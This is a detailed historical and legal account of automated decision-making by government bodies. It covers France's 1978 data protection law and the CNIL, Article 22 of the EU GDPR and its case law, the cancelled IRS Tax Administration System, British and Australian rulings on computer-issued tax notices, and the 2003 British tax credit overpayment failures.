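On 21 March 1974, *Le Monde* published an article by Philippe Boucher headed "SAFARI ou la chasse aux Français" ("SAFARI, or the hunt for the French"). Braibant (1998), in *Données personnelles et société de l'information*, a report to the prime minister, compares the article to George Orwell's *1984*. Some critics recalled the wartime Vichy regime's files on individuals. The authorities' plans for other large data banks also caused alarm. According to Vitalis, in *Informatique et liberté*, officials had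 built up the register in secret, which made matters worse.

Eight days after the article, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer banned new links between ministries' computer systems without his permission. The government kept SAFARI but renamed it the "register for the identification of natural persons". A decree of 8 November 1974 set up a commission on computing and freedom (Commission Informatique et libertés, 1975). Unlike the earlier expert groups, it worked in public.

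The commission's report, which became public in September 1975, proposed a general law on computer files, a permanent independent body to supervise them, and a right for people to see what the files contained about them. Parliament passed the resulting bill, and the president signed it nearly three years and ten months after Boucher's article.

### Articles 2 and 3 of the 1978 Act

Under Article 2, courts could not base a decision that involved assessing human conduct on automatic processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of the same kind could not have such processing as their *sole* basis. Judges therefore had to leave computer profiles out of these assessments, but officials and private decision-makers could use them alongside other grounds.

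Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automatic processing whose results were invoked against them.

Article 2 was much narrower than its reputation might suggest. It did not apply to a program that calculated a housing allowance from rent, income and number of children, even if the program made many errors, because the calculation did not assess anyone's conduct. For the same reason, it would not have covered most of the German fee notices and American benefit calculations described earlier. But an office would have broken the rule if its program scored claimants as honest or dishonest from their job changes and late forms, then cut off everyone with a bad score. If a clerk had to approve each cut-off, the office could argue that the score was no longer the sole basis for the decision.

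Article 3 was broader because it required neither a profile nor a fully automatic decision. Wilma Patino, the Medicare patient whose insurer referred her to "Item 5 on back", could have used a right like this to ask how a computer had arrived at $8.25, if one had.

Braibant's account of the period helps explain the emphasis on profiles. In the 1970s only large organisations could afford mass data processing. Legislators mainly feared that central government would use it for police-style surveillance, and worried less about errors such as a wrong formula in a pension program.

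### The CNIL's power over state files

The Act created the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), an independent regulator that enforces rules on the use of personal data. The consolidated text of JORF's *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1978) shows that in 2006 Parliament, the economic and social council and the three highest courts chose 12 of the commission's 17 members, and no minister could belong to it. The American Data Integrity Boards have no comparable independence.

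A private company usually only had to declare a new file to the CNIL. A ministry needed a law or a regulation to create one, and had to ask the CNIL for its opinion before issuing the regulation. If the opinion was unfavourable, the government could go ahead only with the agreement of the Conseil d'État. In direct response to SAFARI, the Act also required a decree before any body could use the national identification register. In its report for 1985, the CNIL insisted that no one should start such a system before receiving its favourable opinion.

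In 1981 the CNIL gave an unfavourable prior opinion on GAMIN, a health ministry system that processed infants' medical certificates to pick out children who might be at risk. The ministry abandoned the automatic selection. Article 2 alone might not have been enough, because doctors and social workers would still have decided what to do about each child. The prior opinion allowed the CNIL to object to the selection itself.

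Parliament changed this arrangement in 2004. The CNIL gained the power to impose fines, but not on the state, and the government no longer needed the Conseil d'État's agreement to override the CNIL's unfavourable opinions on government files. The ban on a common identifier had already weakened in December 1998, when Parliament allowed the tax authorities to use the social security number. The Constitutional Council accepted this with conditions.

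### Four decades with few cases

The evidence on enforcement is thin, but it suggests that the CNIL and the courts seldom applied Article 2. The CNIL spent much of its early effort registering files. Its first report, covering the period from December 1978, included advice to authorities on drafting the regulations they needed for new systems. By 1994 it had issued 40 simplified standards for common kinds of file, and almost 76% of the files declared that year used a simplified form (CNIL, 1995). The simplified form saved work on routine payrolls and customer lists, but it gave the CNIL little information about how an organisation reached its decisions.

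The CNIL could also warn an organisation or refer it to prosecutors, but referrals were rare, according to its 1985 report. The Act's criminal penalties covered undeclared files and misused data, not a breach of Article 2. Someone who suspected a breach had to find out how the decision was made and then show that nobody had added anything to the computer's result.

The clearest case against a government system came 39 years after the Act and concerned Admission Post-Bac, the website that allocated school leavers to universities. When too many people applied for a degree open to all, the software ranked them by home district, order of preference and family situation, and drew lots to break ties. In August 2017 the CNIL gave the ministry formal notice to stop making these decisions by algorithm alone and to tell applicants more about how the algorithm worked.

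The CNIL relied on Parliament's 2004 version of the rule, which covered decisions with legal effects and no longer required an assessment of conduct. The ministry would have had a better defence under the 1978 wording, since a home address is little evidence of how a person behaves. The CNIL issued its notice eight years after the site opened nationally, when the site had already allocated places to several cohorts of students.

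### Articles 15 and 22 of European law

Article 15 of the 1995 EU data protection directive adopted the French idea. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (GDPR) replaced Article 15 and has applied since May 2018.

| Version | Decisions covered | When full automation is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Administrative or private decisions that assess human conduct from a profile | No exceptions |
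| EU directive, 1995 | Decisions with legal or significant effects, based on an evaluation of personal aspects such as work performance or creditworthiness | Certain contracts; a law with safeguards |
| EU regulation, 2016 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with or without a profile | A necessary contract; a law with safeguards; explicit consent |

The 2016 wording widened both the ban and its exceptions. It mentions profiling only as one kind of automated processing, so the ban can cover an ordinary benefit calculation. But a government can avoid the ban by passing a law that permits the automation and protects the people affected, as Germany did with section 35a. This exception matters more to public authorities than the ones for contracts and consent, because people rarely have a contract with a tax office or a real choice about consenting to its methods.

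The right to know the reasoning became narrower in one respect. Under the 1995 directive, people could ask for the logic behind automatic processing, at least when it led to a fully automated decision. The 2016 regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", chiefly for decisions covered by Article 22. A person whose file an official has reviewed may therefore have a weaker right to an explanation than Article 3 gave in 1978.

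### When a person only approves the result

All three versions depend on the word "sole" or "solely", so an agency can keep its program unchanged and avoid the rule by having an official confirm the result.

A program can in effect make decisions even when an official has to approve each one. Suppose that a program flags 210 claimants a day as likely to be cheating, and one official must confirm each flag before the payments stop. In a seven-hour day, she has two minutes for each file. If she can see only the program's score, she has nothing to check it against. She may also have to write a justification when she rejects a flag but not when she confirms one, which gives her a reason to confirm them all.

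How often she disagrees with the program is useful but inconclusive evidence. If she overturns one flag in 210, she may be approving everything without thinking, or the program may be right almost every time. An auditor could tell which by giving a sample of the same files, without the scores, to officials with more time. If they cleared 40 of the 210 claimants, her review was not catching the mistakes.

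Joint guidelines from European data-protection authorities, revised in February 2018, require the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review was little more than symbolic.

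French university admissions show how hard the limit is to enforce. In 2018 the government replaced Admission Post-Bac with Parcoursup, under which committees at each institution examine applications. In February 2020 the Cour des comptes, the state auditor, found that the most popular courses relied increasingly on automated ranking. In April the Constitutional Council held that an institution could not base its decisions exclusively on an algorithm, because the committee had to assess each applicant's merits. A committee that sets the weights for school marks and then accepts the spreadsheet's ranking has exercised judgement about the criteria, but it may not have considered any particular applicant.

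### The Constitutional Council's conditions of 2018

In 2018 the French Parliament used the exception for decisions authorised by law and amended the 1978 Act to let authorities make individual administrative decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that officials would give up their power to assess each case and that self-learning programs would apply rules nobody could know in advance.

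The Constitutional Council upheld the change on 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the authority had set beforehand, so officials were not surrendering their power to make rules. It attached importance to three safeguards in the law:

- The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
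- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. A judge may also demand details of how the algorithm works.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or religion.

The Council added that the authority must understand its system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled their case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Unlike section 35a, this condition limits the technology as well as the type of decision. An authority could still use machine learning if it trained and tested the model and fixed its rules before use, but it would have to explain each result.

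Under the second safeguard, an official checks the decision after it is made. Officials can then spend an hour on each of five appeals, instead of two minutes on each of 150 cases if they had to approve every file. But this helps only people who appeal, and the American cases showed that few do. Braibant had proposed a similar condition twenty years earlier, arguing that automation treats people equally as long as it does not prevent officials from examining special cases.

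Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the required statement about the algorithm has been void. This gives people a stronger remedy than they had in 1978, at least when they can tell that a program made the decision.

### The EU Court on scores and explanations

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered another way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank had then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted much the same argument in 2014.

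The EU Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

A public agency could use a score in the same way, for example by buying one from a contractor and having officials act on it. The ruling makes it harder to argue that such a decision falls outside Article 22 just because an official signed it. But courts still have to establish how strongly the officials relied on the score. It is less certain how the ruling applies to a score that only selects people for investigation, because an official may then gather fresh evidence before deciding.

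In February 2025 the Court ruled on what people may learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have altered the outcome might help, much as the better food-stamp notice showed the effect of $500 in wages. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

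### Changes in Britain and the European Union

Britain kept Article 22 in its own law when it left the EU, but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction now applies only to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it has a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and have a person intervene if they ask.

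The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and allows ministers to make regulations about what that means. If a clerk simply approves everything, the decisions should therefore still fall under the rules. But the rules are now less strict, since an agency often only has to provide the safeguards. Decisions about disability benefits are an important exception because they depend on health data.

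In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The amendment would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them in the three permitted situations. Automation could also count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to replacing a prohibition that had limited exceptions.

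The criticism is stronger for contracts than for government decisions. The proposal keeps the exception for decisions authorised by law, including the duty to provide safeguards, so a benefit office would need much the same legal authority as before. A lender or an employer would gain more from the new reading of "necessary". The reversed wording could still affect public authorities if courts took it as a reason to stop reading Article 22 as a prohibition.

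EU member states resisted the new wording. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to remove the change to the article's structure. In May, a later compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" to such decisions. But its explanatory notes kept the idea that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also make, and added that the organisation should choose the less intrusive system when several are equally effective.

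A joint draft report by the European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament's talks have since paused because of divisions in its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December news item from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 version of Article 22 remains in force.

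## Computerised tax administration in the United States, Britain and Australia

Tax offices were among the first public bodies to automate their letters, but tax statutes still described the work as done by an individual official. In Britain and Australia, disputes over this mismatch reached the courts decades after the computers arrived. In the United States, Congress intervened much earlier, before the planned computer system had been built.

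### A plan for instant access to tax records

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used the same basic design since the early 1960s. Staff at ten regional service centres typed in tax returns, and couriers took the data on tape to a computer centre in Martinsburg, West Virginia, which updated the national master file of taxpayers' accounts once a week. IRS officials told Congress in 1976 that an item took at least four to five weeks to go through this cycle. About seven million returns a year failed to match an account, for instance because of a wrong Social Security number, and had to go back to a service centre to restart the cycle. About 90% of accounts were not in the database that staff could consult directly.

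The IRS began planning a replacement, the Tax Administration System, in 1968. Each service centre would hold the accounts for its own region, and staff there and in local offices could call up any of them within seconds. Martinsburg would keep a national directory and control the exchange of accounts between regions. The IRS planned to install 8,300 terminals by 1985 and to keep five years of each taxpayer's history instead of three. GAO's *ADP Modernization* (1987), a history of the project, gives an estimated cost of $1.8 billion over 12 years.

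### Surveillance, scores and an unexplained debt

Representative Charles Vanik, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the IRS, warned that without safeguards the system could become one of "harassment, surveillance and political manipulation". He had some reason to worry, because the IRS had recently run a computerised store of general intelligence about taxpayers. Senate investigators found that it had encouraged staff in some districts to collect information on groups with little connection to tax enforcement.

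At the request of Vanik and the chairman of the full committee, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled a panel under Alan Westin, a professor of public law. OTA's *A Preliminary Analysis of the IRS Tax Administration System* (1977) consists largely of questions, because the IRS had described its plans too vaguely for OTA to assess the dangers. OTA recommended that Congress hold hearings to get the answers. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the IRS had not shown the system would protect privacy, but not that the system would have harmed anyone.

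Some of OTA's questions were about fairness rather than spying. The IRS planned to score people who owed tax so that its collectors would pursue the most serious cases first. OTA asked who would decide what counted as serious, and whether the system would take account of facts such as an illness that explained why someone had fallen behind.

OTA also described a case that had already arisen under the old system. Hattie Neal, a taxpayer in New Jersey, claimed a refund of $910 for 1973. The IRS sent her a form stating that it had used the money to adjust her account for 1971. She reportedly asked three times for an explanation or a hearing, and each time received a printout that repeated the result without explaining the debt. When she sued, the IRS asked the court to dismiss the case because she had not given enough detail. The judge refused to make her supply facts "which only the government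 possesses and which its computers will not disclose", and ordered the IRS to explain. He later dismissed her case because she had not fully answered the agency's questions about her deductions.

### Why the project ended

Congress refused to fund the IRS's proposed Tax Administration System for fiscal year 1977 because of doubts about its costs and benefits, and refused again the following year. The IRS had predicted gross benefits of about $2.1 billion for an extra cost of $154 million. GAO's *A Proposed Automated Tax Administration System for Internal Revenue Service* (1976) supported the project but found that the IRS had overestimated the benefits by $606 million and underestimated the costs by about $62 million. GAO's *An Analysis of IRS' Proposed Tax Administration System* (1978) found that a further $458 million of the benefits lacked enough documentation to check. Subtracting both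 amounts leaves about $1 billion, still several times the corrected extra cost of $216 million. But GAO found that the existing computers had plenty of room for growth, so Congress had time to wait.

Concern about privacy grew as the budget dispute went on. In 1977 GAO dismissed a rumoured plan to check taxpayers' daily bank balances electronically, which would have been costly and had no apparent basis in law. GAO's *Privacy Implications of IRS' Proposed Tax Administration System* (1978) reports that the IRS did not intend to collect much new information. GAO still thought Congress might need to tighten the confidentiality laws, because the system would make it easier to link records and derive new information from them. The White House cancelled the project in 1978.

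### Prevented harm or delayed modernisation

The evidence for delay is much better. The IRS went on replacing its computers but kept the old master file, and its separate systems for collection and for examining returns never fitted together. Staff using different systems saw different versions of the same taxpayer's account. The agency restarted the redesign in 1982. In 1987 it expected the new system to cost $4.4 billion over its lifetime, but it was still working with design concepts from the 1950s.

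Congress and the White House were responsible for only part of this. The IRS had spent about eight years planning before it first asked for money. After 1982 it went through four approaches, none of which had got beyond the concept stage by 1987. An IRS official partly blamed repeated changes of leadership.

It is harder to tell whether cancellation also prevented harm, because nobody can observe how the IRS would have used the system. GAO's *Safeguarding Taxpayer Information* (1977) identified untrustworthy users and unauthorised access as the main threats to a network of this type. Cancellation probably reduced the risk from dishonest employees for some years, because they could look through far fewer accounts at a terminal. It did not help people like Neal, whose problem was an unexplained entry in the existing system. Faster access to her account might even have helped an official explain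 the entry.

Congress could have approved the system on condition that the IRS recorded every search and explained every adjustment to a taxpayer's account. That would have dealt with both problems, but legislators would have needed the technical details that OTA could not get.

### British benefit decisions "by a computer"

In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* expressly allows computers to make benefit decisions. Any decision that falls to the Secretary of State under the listed benefit laws may be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section, a deeming provision, also covers computers run by contractors if the contractor could have made the decision. It came into force in stages in 1998 and 1999, and Parliament has since extended it to newer benefits, including universal credit, the main payment for working-age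 people on low incomes.

Tax law had no equally general clause. Section 8 of the Taxes Management Act 1970 requires people to file a tax return if they receive a notice "given" by "an officer of the Board", the board that ran the tax authority. The Act let officials use a computer to complete a tax assessment, but only after an officer had made the decisions needed to reach the amount. By the 2010s, computers at the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), selected people to receive filing notices and issued penalties if they missed the deadline. If the notice was invalid, the taxpayer had no duty to file and owed no penalty for filing late.

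### Rogers and Shaw

In 2017 a judge of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, cancelled penalties against a company because the law required an officer to impose them and a computer had done it. The following year the tribunal applied similar reasoning to the filing notices of two individuals, Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw.

Rogers, who was self-employed, faced penalties of £1,300 for a late 2015–16 return, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. He had no lawyer, and the tribunal decided his appeal on the papers. HMRC's evidence was a specimen letter with no name or signature and computer records showing that it had issued a notice on 6 April 2016. The tribunal held that a "flesh and blood" officer had to give the notice and that the notice had to identify that officer. It remarked that the specimen used "we" where an officer would probably have written "I". Since HMRC had not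 shown that any officer was involved, Rogers did not owe the penalties, and Shaw won on the same grounds.

HMRC appealed, and the Upper Tribunal (2019) reversed both decisions that December. It criticised the lower tribunal for raising the point itself without giving HMRC a chance to respond. It also held that a notice needs the authority of an officer but does not have to name one.

This time HMRC explained how the system worked. A team of officers sets the criteria for who must file. The computer searches the database for people who meet them, and a few officers check a sample of 200 cases for errors. HMRC sends the digital notices itself, while a contractor prints and posts the paper ones. The Upper Tribunal decided that officers who set the criteria have authorised every resulting notice.

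Hans Peter Bull had given much the same answer in Germany in 1964. The argument suits filing notices well, because people either meet the criteria or do not. But under the ruling, if a taxpayer disputed that HMRC's officers had authorised the process, HMRC might have to prove it again with evidence about the year in question.

### Section 103 and the taxpayers it overtook

On 31 October 2019, less than three weeks before the Upper Tribunal hearing, the Treasury minister Jesse Norman announced a law to confirm that automated notices were valid and always had been. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, in force from 22 July 2020, provides that HMRC may do anything an officer can do under tax law, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same legal effect as if an officer had acted. The section is "treated as always having been in force".

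The narrow exception lets a taxpayer keep a victory only if a court or tribunal had ruled before 11 March 2020 that an act was void because no officer had done it, and the ruling had not been overturned by that date. It does not cover Rogers and Shaw, whose victories had already been overturned.

Tax Journal's *HMRC to put beyond doubt legality of automated notices* quotes a critic who objected that people with cases under way would lose them "irrespective of what the judge was going to say". A commentator in Ross Martin's *10 minute soapbox* pointed out that the references to an officer had been a safeguard, and asked what would replace it.

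In his announcement, Norman (2019) said that the government made retrospective law "only where necessary", and that this law would protect public revenue and give taxpayers certainty. HMRC's *Automated Decisions* (2019), a technical note issued the same day, argued that existing legislation already supported the practice. The law would create no new obligations. TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC*, a record of the debate, shows that the government later told a parliamentary committee the law would protect more than £100 billion of tax already collected. Far more was at stake than late-filing penalties, because an invalid notice could also undermine HMRC's later enquiries into the return. Tax Journal's *Retrospective law change on automated processes* explains that the new law protects those enquiries too.

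The government's case is strong for the great majority of taxpayers, who had received a notice, understood it and paid what they owed. A ruling that an officer should have been more closely involved would have given some of them a windfall. However, the £100 billion is the amount HMRC had collected, and the courts might have ordered it to repay far less. The government could also have validated past notices in general but left existing appeals to the courts, which would have met the main objection at a much lower cost.

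Peter Marano lost his appeal because Parliament passed section 103 while it was under way, three months after the first tribunal's decision. He had received a notice to file for 2012–13 but did not send in a return until 2017. HMRC then assessed him for £5.7 million in tax and added a further late-filing penalty of £574,422, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). On his appeal, HMRC produced computer records but no evidence that an officer had authorised the notice or the penalties. The Upper Tribunal said that, without section 103, it would have allowed his appeal on that evidence under the rule in *Rogers and Shaw*.

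The Court of Appeal agreed in July 2024. HMRC now has to prove only that a notice came from HMRC, not that an officer was involved.

### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

British taxpayers argued that a computer's letter did not bind them because no official had made a decision. The Australian tax office later used the same argument against a taxpayer.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest and A$821,000 in tax. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request, a Mr Celantano, spoke to Pintarich by telephone about paying a lump sum, but the two men understood differently what it would cover. Celantano then typed some details into a computer template, which generated and sent a letter that he never read.

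In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him the letter was a mistake. In May 2016 it formally decided to cancel only a small part of the interest, which left him owing most of the A$318,000 he thought he no longer had to pay.

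In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued before the Federal Court of Australia that the tax office had already made its decision in the letter and had no power to make another. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two votes to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest has two elements, a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Pintarich could show the outward act, which was the letter, but Celantano had not considered whether to cancel the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority. The letter therefore had no conclusion to express. The majority accepted that this result might seem unfair and that people might be less able to rely on official letters,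 but thought that letters would rarely be sent without a matching conclusion.

Justice Kerr disagreed on both the law and the prediction. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers make many decisions without human thought. He proposed asking whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority over the request and deliberately caused the letter to be sent. If he had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's mistake, the office could not have disowned it by saying he had meant something else.

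Kerr's approach is better for people who receive official letters, since they can see the letter but not what the official was thinking. The majority's approach protects public money from clerical accidents, and it is somewhat odd to treat an official as having exercised a discretion he had not considered. But the tax office could have borne the cost of its mistake more easily than Pintarich could, and only the tax office could have prevented it, by having someone read the letter. Kerr also noted that the bank might have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

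The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called the refusal a missed opportunity. When a senator asked afterwards how people could trust the tax office's letters, one of its commissioners conceded that the mistake did not look good and promised steps to make automatic letters reliable.

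The British and Australian rulings can be reconciled. HMRC's officers could decide in advance who had to file, because the same criteria applied to everyone. Australian law allowed the tax office to cancel interest only if it was satisfied about certain facts of the taxpayer's case, such as whether he was to blame for the delay, and nobody could settle those facts by designing a template. The distinction was of little help to Pintarich, who could not have known from the letter that no one had considered his request.

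### What a deeming provision settles

If a legal decision requires a mental process, an agency that fully automates one may not have made a decision at all. Deeming provisions remove that doubt by treating the computer's decision as the official's. Huggins cites a July 2017 count of 29 clauses in Australian federal law that authorise computers to make decisions on an official's behalf.

Such a clause settles whether a decision is valid. Suppose a British benefit computer awards a woman a pension of £90 a week when she should get £100, because its records are missing two years of her contributions. Under section 2 the award is a valid decision, even though no officer looked at her claim. This helps the government, because she cannot have the award set aside merely because a machine made it. It also helps her, because she can start drawing the £90 and has a decision to appeal against.

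The clause does not make £90 the right amount. She still has to find out which years are missing and prove that she worked in them, and section 2 gives her no right to be told which years the computer counted. If a programmer left out a rule and thousands of pensions are too low as a result, each award remains a valid decision until somebody corrects it.

A legally valid decision can still be unfair. A computer can issue a late-filing penalty to a taxpayer who was in hospital when the return was due, and section 103 treats that penalty as HMRC's act. The taxpayer can escape it only under a separate rule for people with a "reasonable excuse", and must raise the excuse because the computer does not check for one.

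A deeming provision can sometimes protect the citizen against the agency. If Australian law had treated the output of the tax office's computers as the office's decisions on interest, Pintarich would have had a much better case, because the office could not so easily have relied on what its officer was thinking. He might still have lost, depending on the provision's wording, since a legislature can also let an agency replace a computer's decision when it finds a mistake.

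Both British clauses are broad and, unlike Germany's section 35a, do not exclude decisions that involve discretion. In *Section 103*, a September 2020 article for tax lawyers, Manning, Lloyd and Jackson worried that HMRC could now use artificial intelligence and automate penalties that call for judgement. In Marano's case the Court of Appeal remarked that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". But both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, and the judges said they were not deciding whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. The section's wording contains no such limit, so a later court could read it more widely.

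## British tax credits and the Parliamentary Ombudsman

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 made benefit decisions by computer valid, but someone still had to deal with mistakes. After Britain launched new tax credits in April 2003, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments when MPs refer them, did part of that work.

Despite the name, tax credits were mainly cash payments. Child Tax Credit supported families with children, and Working Tax Credit topped up low wages. The Inland Revenue, which became part of HMRC in 2005, paid them to about six million families. The Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Tax Credits* (2005) explains that the computer checked most claims, calculated the award, issued a notice and paid the money, "all without clerical intervention or review".

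### An overpayment that nobody caused

HMRC calculated tax credits by the year, like income tax. In April it made a provisional award based on the family's income in an earlier year. The computer recalculated the award whenever the family reported a change during the year. After the year ended, HMRC worked out the final amount from the family's actual income. If it had paid too much, it recovered the difference, usually by reducing the next award.

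Suppose a couple have two school-age children, and the father works full time for £12,000 a year. At 2003–04 rates, they could receive at most £7,080. HMRC reduced this by 37p for every pound of income above £5,060, or 0.37 × (£12,000 − £5,060) = £2,568. Their provisional award was therefore £4,512, or £376 a month.

In October the mother takes a job and earns £4,500 before the tax year ends. HMRC ignored the first £2,500 of any rise in income, so it counts £2,000 of her wages. The family's entitlement for the year falls by 0.37 × £2,000 = £740, to £3,772. HMRC encouraged families to report a rise in income during the year but did not require it. If the couple wait until the year ends to report the rise, they will owe £740.

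Reporting the job on the first day only partly solves the problem. By then HMRC has paid half of the old award, £2,256, which leaves £1,516 for the other six months. The family's payments fall from £376 to £253 a month. About half of that cut reflects their lower entitlement. HMRC uses the other half to recover money it paid in the summer, when the father's wage was their only income.

Every figure HMRC held was correct, and the mother had done what the scheme was meant to encourage. If HMRC learned of a rise in income later in the year, it had fewer payments left from which to recover the overpayment, and it set no limit on how much it could reduce them.

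### What faulty software added

When one partner in a couple reported a change in income, a software fault could reset the other partner's income to zero. It led HMRC to overpay 60,000 customers a total of about £45 million before it corrected the program.

In the example, the computer would record the mother's £4,500 and delete the father's £12,000. The couple's income would then appear to be below £5,060, so they would get the full £7,080. By April they would have received £3,308 too much. If an official noticed the error in January, the couple would already have received more than their entitlement for the whole year, and the computer would stop their payments until the new tax year.

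A woman the Ombudsman calls Mrs F spotted this fault as soon as she read her award notice. She tried to telephone HMRC 77 times during April 2003 and then sent a recorded letter, but nobody acted on it. In September she reached an operator who corrected the award. She was entitled to £64 a week, but HMRC paid her £11.53 because it was recovering the excess.

A larger fault affected about 455,000 households. The main computer system did not register payments that a separate system had already made, and issued them again. HMRC wrote off debts below £300 but pursued about 82,000 households for larger sums.

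HMRC's emergency measures caused still more overpayments. HMRC had cut the time for testing the system, which was unstable for about four months after the launch and left hundreds of thousands of families without money. Local offices sent them cheques. Once the system was working again, it paid the same families in full without counting the cheques, and later reduced their awards to recover the duplicate payments.

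### The Ombudsman's report of June 2005

Ann Abraham, the Ombudsman, received 37 complaints about tax credits in the year to March 2004 and 216 in the following year. By spring 2005 they made up almost a quarter of her parliamentary work. She upheld, at least in part, 78% of the tax credit complaints she finished investigating in 2004–05, compared with about a third for all departments.

Only 253 people had complained, out of six million families, so Abraham relied on official statistics to gauge the scale of the problem. They showed that in the first year HMRC had overpaid 1,879,000 awards, a third of all awards, by a total of £1.93 billion. It had also underpaid 713,000 households by a total of £464 million.

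Nobody knew how many of the overpayments came from official mistakes. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Second Report*, published in 2007 by the MPs who examine government spending, noted that the computer did not automatically record the cause of an overpayment. Abraham's "very conservative" estimate was that at least 250,000 families faced recovery because of HMRC's errors. Most of the rest probably came from the annual design or from late and inaccurate reports by claimants. HMRC's analysis attributed overpayments mainly to rising incomes and out-of-date information.

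Abraham was surprised that the system did not send obviously strange cases to a person. It had accepted a year's childcare costs of £2,704 as a weekly figure, and had treated two men from unrelated claims as a couple. It had also accepted a man who worked 42 hours a week for no income. HMRC later pointed out that this combination could be genuine, because claimants gave their current hours but their previous year's income. That is a good reason not to reject such claims automatically, but an official could have telephoned the man to check.

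Abraham's most serious finding was that HMRC was guilty of maladministration because it committed itself to recovering overpayments before it knew the facts. HMRC had promised in its code of practice not to reclaim an overpayment if it had made a mistake and the claimant could reasonably have thought the payments were right. But the computer began making deductions before any official had considered either point. The claimant then had to ask HMRC to apply its own code, and the deductions continued for months while it decided.

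Richard Drabble, a barrister specialising in public law, had argued that the practice was also unlawful. In April 2005 HMRC was still waiting for legal advice, and Abraham left the question open. In the United States, Social Security had been required since *Califano v. Yamasaki* to offer a hearing on a waiver request before it withheld money, whereas British claimants could not appeal to a tribunal against recovery of tax credits.

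Even a successful challenge did not always stop the computer from recovering a debt. HMRC wrote off Mr T's debt in February 2004, after Abraham had intervened, but in April the computer started recovering it again. By March 2005, HMRC had sent cheques in about 2,400 cases to compensate people for mistaken deductions that it could not stop.

Abraham made 12 recommendations. HMRC should decide whether a debt was recoverable before taking any money, explain how the debt had arisen, and tell people how to dispute it. Deductions during the year should follow the limits that applied after it ended, which were 10% of the award for the poorest families and 25% for most others. She also asked for consideration of two more expensive changes:

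- writing off all the overpayments that official error had caused in the first two years
- adopting the test for social security benefits, under which claimants generally repaid money only if they had misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact, and could appeal to a tribunal

### What the government refused and what it changed

On the day the report came out, Prime Minister Tony Blair apologised to the families who had suffered hardship. Dawn Primarolo, the minister responsible, promised in an emergency statement to suspend recovery in disputed cases and raised the possibility of writing off up to £1 billion, according to The Independent.

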